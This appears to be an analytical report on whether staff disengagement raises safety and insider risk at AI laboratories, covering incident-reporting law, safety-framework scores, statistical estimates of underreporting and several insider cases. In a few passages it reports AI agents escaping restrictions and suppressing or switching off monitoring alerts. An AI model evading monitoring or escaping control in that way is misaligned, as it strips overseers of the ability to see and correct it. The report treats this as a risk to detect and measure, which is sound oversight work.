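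The deadlines in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident or concludes that one has occurred. If an engineer sees an incident and keeps quiet, the developer may not know it has anything to report. A company whose staff have stopped speaking up could therefore meet every deadline while most of its incidents stay hidden. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Some of those delays could be due to late discovery and others to reluctance to publish.

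SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes most near misses, which are what a laboratory most needs its staff to report.

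California's whistleblower protection has similar limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all contractors. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

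Protected employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include newspapers or private auditors such as METR. California's general labour law protects a wider group of employees, but only when they report suspected violations of the law, and an employee may be worried about something dangerous but legal.

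The most useful part of SB 53 for preventing silence may be its follow-up requirements. Large developers must give anyone who uses the anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity helps staff who are afraid to report, and the updates help those who think reporting is futile. An assessor should check what the updates contain, because repeated messages saying only that the matter is under review would probably discourage staff.

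The EU Code goes further on culture by committing companies that sign its safety and security chapter to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples of signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Other examples are that staff actively use the internal channels and that the company acts appropriately on their reports. These signs cover both fear of reporting and the belief that it is futile, but they are only indicators, and the Code sets no minimum score. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code applies only to its signatories, though other developers still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

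### What companies promise

Companies also make their own commitments in published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. One group of criteria covers risk culture, which includes the tone leaders set, staff awareness of risk and whether people feel free to speak up.

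Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, and Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent. NVIDIA earned its score for building awareness of risk into daily work, which doesn't show that staff can safely disagree with a manager. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or lower on having a body that can challenge management's decisions. OpenAI scored 50 per cent on that criterion because its Safety Advisory Group can challenge management but its leaders can make decisions without the group.

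These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and they warn that documented commitments may not match practice. A company could score zero even though its staff openly challenge the chief executive, or score well with an anonymous channel that nobody trusts. A low score still means that an employee who suffers retaliation has no clear promise to point to. An assessor can use the frameworks to list what each company has promised, then ask staff whether they have ever seen the company keep those promises.

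### Why a raw count of reports misleads

A rise in reports can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared six months of medication error data from eight units in two hospitals with a questionnaire on how well each team worked. Units with better leadership and better relationships among staff had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected the better teams to make fewer errors. The rates varied as much as tenfold between units.

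Edmondson proposed that people in the better units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Some of the error data depended on staff reporting errors, so openness could raise the recorded rates even if staff made no more errors. A researcher who did not know the error rates or the questionnaire results then spent time in the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about errors. His ranking closely matched the recorded error rates.

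The study covered only eight units, so other explanations remain possible, such as differences between patients. It also doesn't show how large the effect would be at an AI laboratory. But it is a good reason not to treat the team with the most reports as the worst team.

A larger study, *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008), compared the injuries that 38 construction companies had logged for the US workplace safety regulator with insurance records of injuries to their workers. It also surveyed 1,390 employees about safety climate, which is roughly how seriously they thought their company took safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to log 81 per cent of the injuries they should have, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one.

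If two such companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the one with the good climate 53. The logs alone would make the better company look nearly three times as dangerous. Since these injuries had already reached the insurer, some were probably missing from the logs because the employer left them out, not because workers kept quiet. An assessor at an AI laboratory should therefore also check whether staff reports to managers reach the official incident log.

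To interpret a count of reports, a laboratory needs an independent estimate of how many incidents occurred. For example, someone outside the reporting teams could search the system logs every quarter for attempts by AI agents to get around their restrictions, then check which attempts staff had reported.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the logs | 40 | 30 |
| Incidents that staff reported | 10 | 18 |
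| Reporting rate | 25% | 60% |
| Incidents that nobody reported | 30 | 12 |

Incidents fell by a quarter, but reports rose by 80 per cent because the reporting rate more than doubled. A chart of reports alone would look alarming. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two rates are about 14 to 40 per cent and 42 to 75 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change, provided that the incidents are independent of one another. If reports fell back to 10 in the next quarter, staff could have reported 10 of 12 incidents or 10 of 60.

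Some incidents will be missing from the logs too, and the overlap between the logs and the reports can help to estimate how many. Suppose staff made 15 valid reports in the first quarter, of which 10 matched incidents in the logs. Two-thirds of the incidents that staff reported were therefore in the logs. If the same share of all incidents was logged, the 40 logged incidents imply a total of about 60. Adding the 5 unmatched reports to the 40 logged incidents gives 45 known incidents, so about 15 are in neither source. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that logged incidents are as likely to be reported as unlogged ones. Obvious incidents are likely to appear in both sources, in which case the true total would be higher than 60.

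A low reporting rate may mean that staff missed incidents, not that they kept quiet about them. If staff saw only 16 of the 40 incidents in the first quarter, they would have reported 10 of the 16 they knew about, or about 63 per cent, and the larger problem would be that nobody noticed the other 24. Confidential interviews and records of who opened which log can help to separate the two problems. An assessor could also plant a few harmless anomalies where staff are sure to see them and count how many they report.

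The logs have to be hard for staff or models to alter. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If that happened more often in the second quarter than in the first, the logs would contain fewer incidents and the reporting rate would rise even though nothing had improved. The laboratory also needs to use the same definition of an incident every quarter, because a manager can lower the total by reclassifying an escape attempt as a software bug.

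## How to estimate the risk of deliberate harm by insiders

Deliberate harm is much rarer than careless reviews and unreported incidents, which happen often enough for an assessor to count. A laboratory may go years without catching a thief, saboteur or spy, either because it has none or because it has not found them. The laboratory therefore has to rely on studies of insiders caught at other organisations, and most of those studies leave out staff who did nothing wrong.

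### The critical-pathway model

Many insider-risk analysts use the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk, a model that Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described in detail in 2015. In this model, a deliberate attack is the end of a process in which risk builds up in one person over time.

Suppose an engineer left his last job after breaking rules (a predisposition). He then misses a promotion and falls into debt (stressors). He starts quarrelling with colleagues and downloading files he doesn't need for work (concerning behaviours). His manager moves him to a dull project without discussing any of this and leaves his access unchanged (a poor organisational response). In the model, each step makes an attack more likely. A better manager might have asked about the debt, explained the missed promotion and removed the unnecessary access.

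Shaw (2024) also includes mitigating factors, which lower the risk, and "crime scripts", the plans and precautions that come shortly before an attack. The model has no separate category for disengagement. It emphasizes disgruntlement, which Shaw defines as feeling much more anger, blame and victimhood than one's peers. An employee who has merely lost interest in the job may show none of these.

The evidence is better for parts of the model than for the whole. Researchers have found personality problems, alcohol and drug abuse, and stress at work among insiders known to have harmed their employers. But about one in ten Americans has a personality disorder, and very few of them attack their employer. No large study has yet shown that a high score on the model predicts who will attack.

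In a pilot comparison by the model's creators, proven insiders scored about 52 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27, and people believed to be harmless scored 15. This order is encouraging, but it may not show that the model can predict harm. An investigator's file on a convicted spy contains far more about debts and quarrels than an ordinary personnel file does, so the spy would score higher than an employee who had led a similar life. Managers may also refer people for investigation because of the same behaviours that the model counts. A fairer test would be to score thousands of employees before any harm had occurred, then track who went on to cause it.

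The model is also based on people who were caught, so it may work badly for careful insiders, and its creators expect it to miss some of them. Ana Montes, for example, spied for Cuba for about 16 years while doing well as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

Over 2,000 practitioners have trained in the model, and Shaw describes additions based on their experience. These include stress from mergers, redundancies and changes of leadership, and stress that affects a whole community, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The additions are plausible, but they make the model less useful for telling employees apart. If a laboratory reorganises its research division, everyone in it gets the same new stressor. Shaw also runs a company that advises on insider risk, so independent tests would be more persuasive than practitioners' approval.

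### CPNI's 120 cases

In 2013, the UK's CPNI published a study of 120 insider cases from British organisations. About three-quarters of the insiders acted on their own initiative after joining, while only 6 per cent joined intending to abuse their access. This suggests that background checks before hiring are not enough. Financial gain was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases and ideology in 20 per cent. Revenge was the main motive in only 6 per cent, although an insider who mainly wants money may also resent the employer.

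CPNI also found weaknesses in how the employers managed and supervised their staff. However, the study had no comparison group of harmless staff, so it can't show which features distinguish insiders from other staff. For example, 82 per cent of the insiders were men. If 82 per cent of the staff in similar jobs were also men, men would be no more likely than women to be insiders.

The same problem would apply to disengagement. Suppose 30 of the 120 insiders, or a quarter, had been disengaged before they acted. If 20 per cent of all staff at their employers were disengaged, disengaged people would be about a third more likely than others to become insiders. If 40 per cent were disengaged, the same 30 cases would mean that disengaged people were half as likely as others to become insiders.

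### The Carnegie Mellon study

The 2016 Carnegie Mellon study by Moore and colleagues is more directly relevant because it began with engagement. The researchers examined three incidents in which disgruntled insiders had intentionally caused harm. Using public sources, they rated each insider's job engagement, perceived organisational support and connectedness with co-workers from −2 to +2 for the early, middle and late periods of the incident.

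Perceived support was negative overall in all three cases, job engagement in two and connectedness in one. With the cases combined, all three measures fell as the incidents progressed. The researchers were surprised that one insider seemed fairly engaged in the job while acting against the employer.

This was one reason they switched from measuring job engagement to measuring perceived organisational support. Organisational support also had the strongest negative correlation of the three with harmful behaviour at work in earlier research, and they had to keep their next survey short enough for people to answer. Their later surveys therefore did not test whether disengaged staff are more dangerous.

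Few people will admit to sabotage in a questionnaire, so Moore and colleagues asked insider-threat professionals to describe their own organisations. One person from each organisation estimated how often staff committed theft or sabotage using computers, and how well supported and fairly treated employees typically felt. The survey received 25 responses, 23 of them usable.

Organisations that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehaviour (estimated slope −1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). Those that scored one point higher on organisational justice, or how fairly they treat people, scored about a third of a point lower on misbehaviour (slope −0.35, interval −0.78 to −0.12). Both relationships were statistically significant, but the intervals overlap, so the survey is weak evidence that support matters more than justice.

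Moore and colleagues do not generalise from these results. They found their respondents through an insider-threat information-sharing group and its members' contacts, so the sample was not random. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers used statistical estimates for the missing answers. They also say more research is needed to establish whether the relationship is causal.

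Applying the survey at a laboratory raises two further problems. The same person rated both the support and the misbehaviour, so a respondent who disliked their employer might have given it bad marks for both. The survey also compared organisations, so it doesn't show that the employees who feel least supported are the ones who steal.

The study also simulates an organisation of about 1,000 people. It assumes that 0.2 per cent of disgruntled employees start an attack each year. With about 150 disgruntled employees, that gives 0.3 attacks a year, or six in 20 years. The number of attacks halved when the researchers halved the rate at which employees became dissatisfied and increased by 50 per cent the rate at which they became satisfied again.

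This result follows from the simulation's assumption that attacks come only from disgruntled employees, so reducing their number has to reduce attacks. Moore and colleagues took the size of the disgruntled group from Gallup's figure of 18 per cent for "actively disengaged" workers, whom Gallup described at the time as more or less out to damage their company. That treats a survey category as a group of potential attackers, which is a much stronger claim than saying they are unhappy or put in little effort.

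### Ways to assess people and programmes

Psychologists developed **structured professional judgement** mainly to assess the risk of violence. A trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors, considers how they fit together in the particular case, and decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The assessor doesn't follow a formula and can therefore take account of an unusual fact, such as a foreign official's offer to pay for an employee's travel. However, different assessors may reach different conclusions, so a laboratory should have two people judge each case separately before they compare notes. The method is too slow for screening a whole workforce and makes most sense when there is already a specific concern.

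**Indicator scoring** adds up warning signs to produce a number. Shaw describes Pathfinder, a tool that uses the critical-pathway model and takes about two hours to score a new case. A shorter version takes 20 minutes. Scoring 5,000 employees once would take 10,000 hours with the longer version, or nearly six people working full-time for a year. The shorter version would take about 1,700 hours.

According to Shaw, different raters give similar scores on Pathfinder, and the two tools' scores correlate closely. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that either tool is accurate, since both could be wrong in the same way.

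Shaw describes software that scores employees' communications for anger, blame and a sense of victimhood. At an AI laboratory, this could easily flag the wrong people. A safety researcher who writes "you ignored my warning, and now we are launching anyway" has expressed both anger and blame. The laboratory would need to find out how often the software flags people who are only disagreeing with a decision.

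**Behavioural anomaly detection** looks for departures from normal activity in computer records. For example, the software may learn that an engineer usually opens 50 files a day, and raise an alert when she opens 5,000. It measures actions rather than attitudes, so it could catch a thief who seems happy at work. But researchers at AI laboratories often run experiments at three in the morning or move large amounts of data before a deadline, which can cause false alarms, and a patient insider might avoid detection by copying only a few files a day.

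Companies rarely publish records of real employees' activity, so much of the research uses artificial data from Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division. The data simulates log-ins, emails, web visits and file copies at an invented company, and includes attacks that follow set scenarios. In one, an employee starts working after hours, uses a removable drive, uploads data to a site that publishes leaks and soon leaves the company. Software that learns to recognise this pattern may not recognise a different one.

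The artificial company also has far more malicious insiders than a laboratory would expect. In one widely used version of the data, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In the artificial company, it would flag 63 malicious insiders and about nine harmless people, so 87 per cent of its alerts would be correct. At a laboratory with one malicious insider among 5,000 staff, it would flag about 50 harmless people, and fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The same detector produces a much smaller share of correct alerts at the laboratory because the base rate, the proportion of staff who are malicious, is much lower there.

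**Programme audits** assess the organisation instead of its employees. In Shaw's version, managers go through each stage of the critical pathway and ask whether their policies would work there. For example, they ask whether hiring checks would reveal an earlier violation and whether anyone notices when an employee is under severe stress. Shaw also uses the audit to trace how a past insider got through each layer of protection. A laboratory can run an audit without predicting who will attack, which is a large advantage when attacks are so rare. However, a good result shows only that the protections look sound, so the laboratory should also have a trusted person act as a malicious insider and try to get past them.

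### What laboratories should report

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed what AI developers should tell regulators about insider threats. They divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

| | Question | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more could an insider do with internal models than with public ones? | Tests of help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks; whether models refuse harmful requests from authorised staff |
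| Motive | How does the company check for people who might cause harm? | Background checks for high-risk roles; security violations, with or without malice; number of people flagged |
| Opportunity | Who could cause harm, and would anyone notice? | Number of people with access to weights, fine-tuning or models without safety filters; logging; tests of insider attacks |

Developers would send this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed description of the controls would help an insider evade them. They would update the annex at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change or serious incident undermined the argument that using a model internally was safe.

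The access counts are probably the most useful numbers, because a laboratory can count exactly how many people are able to copy model weights but can only guess how many might want to. Delaney and colleagues also ask about the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily leave out when it counts access to its latest model.

The number of people flagged is much harder to interpret because it depends on how many people the laboratory checks. Two laboratories might each flag five people out of 5,000, even though one examines everyone's activity and the other investigates only when a colleague complains. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety if the company also has thorough vetting and strong deterrence, but the number would mean more if the laboratory also reported how many people it had checked and how many simulated attacks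 its checks had caught.

The list does not include employee engagement. It also omits harms that don't involve access to internal models, so the proposal would not fully cover a person who secretly recorded business meetings.

Even good controls may not stop an insider who has help from a government. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the company's ASL-3 security standard and said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic may have improved its defences since, but an assessor should not assume that a laboratory's controls would stop such a person unless a recent test has shown it. OpenAI's safety framework says that safeguards need to be robust to malicious actors inside and outside the company, but stating this aim does not show that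 it has been met.

### Three cases from AI companies

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. He had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI trade secrets and given it to China, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. According to his 2024 indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer.

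Prosecutors also alleged that in December 2023 Ding let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work when he was in China. This is the closest that any of the three cases comes to neglect of work. But arranging a false attendance record is a form of concealment, and someone who does it may or may not have lost interest in the job. The public record best supports ambition in the Chinese technology industry as his motive.

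The second case has not led to a criminal conviction. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. If the allegations are true, Li had decided to leave, which is exit in Hirschman's terms. The allegations don't show whether he had stopped caring about his work beforehand, since someone can work hard until the last day and still take files to the next job.

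The third case is still before the courts. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, but security cameras allegedly showed him near it several times and checking behind the television on 5 October. Security staff found a similar device in his bag that day.

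The complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' locations, and that a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building and hiding recorders. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he accessed customer data, source code or model weights without permission.

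Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" in an email quoted in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Pernik pointed out that the government had not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and said it had shared no evidence of either. He also objected to the attention paid to Alfozan's nationality.

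Prosecutors have been unsure of the motive of the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters. In an October filing, they suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). By November, however, they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. The judge, who had earlier refused bail, then granted it and said there was "no spy story" at that point (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

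At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that another of his lawyers, David Rizk, expected most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The two prosecution statements may be compatible, since an engineer can have confidential material on a computer without having stolen it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

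None of these accounts includes an engagement survey or a record of declining effort, so they don't show whether the three men were disengaged before the alleged harm began. Prosecutors and employers had little reason to discuss it. If Alfozan did what the complaint alleges, he put considerable effort into the recording, but that wouldn't show how carefully he did his job.

The cases are more useful for judging which methods might have worked. An engagement survey would probably have missed all three, especially since an insider can give cheerful answers. Records of unusual file copying were relevant to the Google and xAI cases. In Alfozan's case, someone found the alleged recorder in the room, and monitoring only file downloads would have missed it.

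### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are disengaged. Suppose also that each year 1 in 2,000 disengaged employees deliberately causes serious harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. These rates are invented, including the fivefold difference between them.

The disengaged group would then account for 0.5 expected cases a year (1,000 ÷ 2,000), and the other 4,000 employees for 0.4. The total is 0.9, or about nine cases in ten years. Disengaged employees would be a fifth of the staff but account for more than half of the cases.

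If the laboratory flagged all 1,000 disengaged staff, it would find half a case a year on average, with about 1,999 false alarms for every true case. It would also miss the 0.4 cases a year among staff who were not disengaged.

If disengaged employees had the same rate as everyone else, the laboratory would expect 0.5 cases a year instead of 0.9. Improving engagement could therefore prevent at most 0.4 cases a year, and only if disengagement itself causes the extra risk.

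The next table varies the rate for disengaged staff and keeps the rate for other staff at 1 in 10,000. The last row uses the rate that Moore and colleagues assumed for disgruntled employees.

| Yearly rate among disengaged staff | Cases among disengaged staff | Total cases | False alarms per true case if all 1,000 are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,999 |
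| 1 in 500 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 499 |

The total number of cases depends heavily on the assumed rate, but flagging everyone who is disengaged is a bad idea in every row. That would still be true if most insiders went undetected. Randy Watt, whose consulting firm sells security assessments to companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no evidence for the figure in the article. If he were right, and the rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 covered only the insiders who get caught, the true rates would be seven times as high. Flagging all the disengaged staff would still produce about 285 false alarms per true case.

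Suppose the laboratory added a second test, the detector described earlier, which catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other people. If it checked only the disengaged group, it would find 0.45 cases a year and wrongly flag about 10 people. If it checked everyone, it would find 0.81 cases and wrongly flag about 50. Checking only disengaged staff would therefore avoid about 40 mistaken investigations a year but miss almost half of the cases that the detector could have found.

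The laboratory can narrow the estimate more directly by looking at who has access. If 200 of the 5,000 employees can copy the model weights and they are as likely as the average employee to cause harm, the laboratory should expect 0.036 cases a year among them, or about one in 28 years. Such cases would be rare, but the harm from stolen weights could be very large, so the laboratory should estimate the chance and the damage separately. Removing unnecessary access from 100 of these people would halve the expected number of cases among those with access, regardless of staff morale.

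A laboratory could not check the assumed rates against its own history. If 1,000 disengaged employees each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing harm every year, the expected number of cases over three years would be 1.5, and there would be a 22 per cent chance of none. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of none would be 74 per cent. Three years without a case would therefore be unsurprising at either rate.

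Ten laboratories of this size could learn more by pooling their records. In three years, they would expect 15 cases among disengaged staff if the higher rate were correct and three if the lower one were, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. They would have to catch nearly all the insiders who deliberately caused harm and know who had been disengaged beforehand. Because no laboratory should see its employees' individual survey answers, an outside surveyor would have to keep those answers for years and match them to the cases.

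## Does disengagement itself add meaningful risk?

The estimates of insider cases used an invented rate for disengaged staff because no study seems to have measured the real rate at an AI laboratory. The rates at which disengaged staff miss faults, cause security lapses and leave incidents unreported also seem to be unmeasured there. Studies of other industries have found more accidents where engagement is low, but most do not establish whether low engagement causes them. A laboratory needs to know whether disengagement causes harm before it spends money on morale, because it could instead spend the money on shortening review queues or tightening access controls.

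### Accidents and errors in other industries

Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, combined 203 samples covering 186,440 people and found support for two explanations of how safely people work. One is that demands such as hazards and complex tasks burn people out, which makes them work less safely. The other is that resources such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment make people more engaged, and engaged people work more safely.

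The most important demand differed between industries, but a supportive environment was the most important resource in all of them. The finding about support may therefore apply to a laboratory better than the findings about physical hazards. All three researchers worked at American universities, and the paper's library record lists no funder.

Gallup's *The Relationship Between Engagement at Work and Organizational Outcomes*, the eleventh edition of its Q12 meta-analysis, is much larger. It covers 736 studies of 183,806 business units and teams, with about 3.35 million employees, and compares the most engaged quarter of units with the least engaged quarter.

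| Outcome | Median difference in favour of the most engaged units |
|---|---|
| Accidents | 63% |
| Patient deaths and falls | 58% |
| Defects | 32% |
| Shrinkage (theft) | 28% |

Gallup's figures imply that if a unit in the bottom quarter for engagement had 100 accidents, a comparable unit in the top quarter would have about 37. That gap is large, but it leaves out the middle half of units. Gallup also reports a correlation of 0.49 between engagement and performance. Because this is for a composite of outcomes, after a correction for measurement error, it doesn't show how closely engagement is related to safety.

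Gallup did this research using data from its own clients, and it sells the questionnaire. It claims on a promotional page that past meta-analyses provide "strong evidence of a causal relationship", but the results in the table are differences between units, which could have causes other than engagement.

A smaller review of hospitals and other health services found a weaker relationship. *The Association Between Health Care Staff Engagement and Patient Safety Outcomes* combined 11 studies of 30,490 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between engagement and patient safety. For errors and other adverse events, the correlation was −0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.26 to −0.13), based on four studies and 2,633 people. The strength of the findings did not depend on how researchers defined engagement.

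A correlation of −0.20 means that engagement accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in errors. If both measures followed bell curves, about 56 per cent of the less engaged half would have more errors than the median, compared with 44 per cent of the more engaged half. Someone's engagement score alone is therefore a poor predictor of their error rate. Health care is closer to safety review than construction or retail is, since much of the work involves noticing that something is wrong. The health care correlation is thus probably a better guide for a laboratory than Gallup's 63 per cent.

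### Why a modest effect could matter at a laboratory

A mistake at an AI laboratory could harm far more people than a nurse's mistake, which usually harms one patient, because a handful of laboratory staff may check a decision that affects millions of users. The 2024 open letter from AI company employees described current and former staff as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", according to The Hill. The letter was about the right to criticise employers, but the people who read dangerous-capability tests are in a similar position.

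Suppose five people at a company of 5,000 assess whether a model is safe to launch. If all five stopped paying attention, the company's disengaged share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, a change too small to show in its staff survey. But the company can choose who does this job and check their work closely, which it can't do for all 5,000.

Disengagement could also weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a fault causes harm only if a reviewer misses it, an engineer ignores the monitoring alert, and a colleague who sees the model misbehave doesn't report it. In a normal month, each person lapses 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so all three lapse together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose a badly run reorganisation leaves the whole department disengaged for one month in five, and in those months each person lapses 40 per cent of the time, still independently.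 All three lapse together 6.4 per cent of the time in the bad months, and about 1.4 per cent of the time overall.

Each person lapses 16 per cent of the time on average. If their lapses were independent, all three would lapse at once 0.4 per cent of the time. The true figure is more than three times as high because the lapses tend to coincide. Over 90 per cent of these joint failures would occur in the bad months.

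These rates are invented, and the argument depends on disengagement affecting a whole department at once. A meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues gives some indirect support for looking at groups. They found that individual knowledge and motivation had the strongest relationship with safe behaviour, but the group's safety climate had the strongest relationship with accidents and injuries. Safety climate is different from engagement, though.

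### Bad management as the common cause

A bad manager can make staff lose interest and also make accidents more likely. For example, a manager who gives reviewers too little time will annoy them and cause them to miss faults. Engagement and review quality would fall together, but restoring engagement would do little good unless the reviewers also got more time.

This is a serious problem for Gallup's evidence in particular. Gallup describes the Q12 as a measure of how employees perceive the quality of people management in their unit, so a correlation between Q12 scores and accidents could be mostly a correlation between management and accidents. Working conditions also seem to affect safety directly. In *Behaving safely under pressure*, Bronkhorst (2015) surveyed more than 6,000 Dutch health workers and found that work pressure and all the job resources studied, such as autonomy, were directly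 related to safety behaviour.

Job resources could be a common cause of engagement and errors. Schaufeli's *New meta-analysis on job demands, resources, outcomes and work engagement* reports a correlation of 0.37 between job resources and engagement across 113 samples. If job resources were the only reason that engagement and errors correlate at −0.20, job resources would have to correlate with errors at about −0.54 (0.37 × −0.54 ≈ −0.20), much more strongly than engagement does.

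But job resources are only part of management. If management as a whole had a correlation of 0.7 with engagement, it would need a correlation of only −0.29 with errors to explain the link between engagement and errors. That is quite possible, so the existing correlations can't rule out management as a common cause.

The best reply is that bad management may do its damage through disengagement. For example, if a manager never tells reviewers what happened to the faults they found, the reviewers may conclude that nobody cares, lose interest, stop reading closely and miss more faults.

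*Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* traced injuries back to senior managers who gave little priority to their staff's psychological health. Their teams became more exhausted, and exhausted staff reported more injuries in the survey and left more out of official reports. The study measured exhaustion, so the same sequence might not hold for staff who are well rested but bored. Turner, Barling and Dawson (2021) mention higher engagement as one of several ways employment practices might affect an organisation's results.

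The two versions of the argument lead to different advice. If management affects safety mainly by taking away time, tools or clear instructions, the laboratory should fix those and needn't worry much about morale. If management affects safety mainly by making staff lose interest, then changes that don't affect the workload, such as better feedback, should also help. Either way, asking staff to be more enthusiastic without changing how managers treat them is unlikely to achieve much.

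### Incidents as a cause of disengagement

People may also disengage because something went wrong. *Adverse Events and Burnout* linked a survey of 603 nurses in 30 units of a large American hospital to the hospital's incident reports for the previous year. Nurses in units with more adverse events were more burned out. The relationship was stronger among nurses who identified closely with their workgroup, and weaker where the safety climate was good.

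A laboratory that first surveyed its staff after a serious escape by its AI agents would have trouble telling whether low engagement in the team responsible had contributed to the escape or resulted from weeks of investigation and blame.

Measuring engagement before incidents occur makes it less likely that the two are linked only because incidents lower engagement. Gallup says its series of meta-analyses has found "predictive" relationships between attitudes and later results, as well as relationships at a single point in time. Earlier measurement doesn't rule out a common cause, because a team with a bad manager in spring probably still has the same manager in autumn.

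Causation could also run both ways, which would be worse for a laboratory than either direction alone, because an incident that makes a team less attentive could lead to further incidents. The nursing study suggests that a good safety climate might weaken the effect of incidents on attention.

### Are laboratory staff too committed for this to matter?

If laboratory staff are so committed that few become disengaged, the total risk is small even if each disengaged person is a serious problem.

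The letter Pacing the Frontier is the best-known public sign of commitment. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees had signed it, according to The Next Web. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

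The letter is good evidence that many staff at these companies care about where AI is heading, but its signatories were self-selected. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees (a round number for illustration), they would be about 8 per cent of its staff. Even if all of them were fully engaged, the engaged share of the company could be anywhere from about 8 to 100 per cent.

Signing was also easier than it might look, because OpenAI employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their own boss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a supportive statement from OpenAI.

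An earlier letter, in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI, is probably a better sign of conviction, although its signatories were also self-selected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* says the two companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signatories risked annoying their employers.

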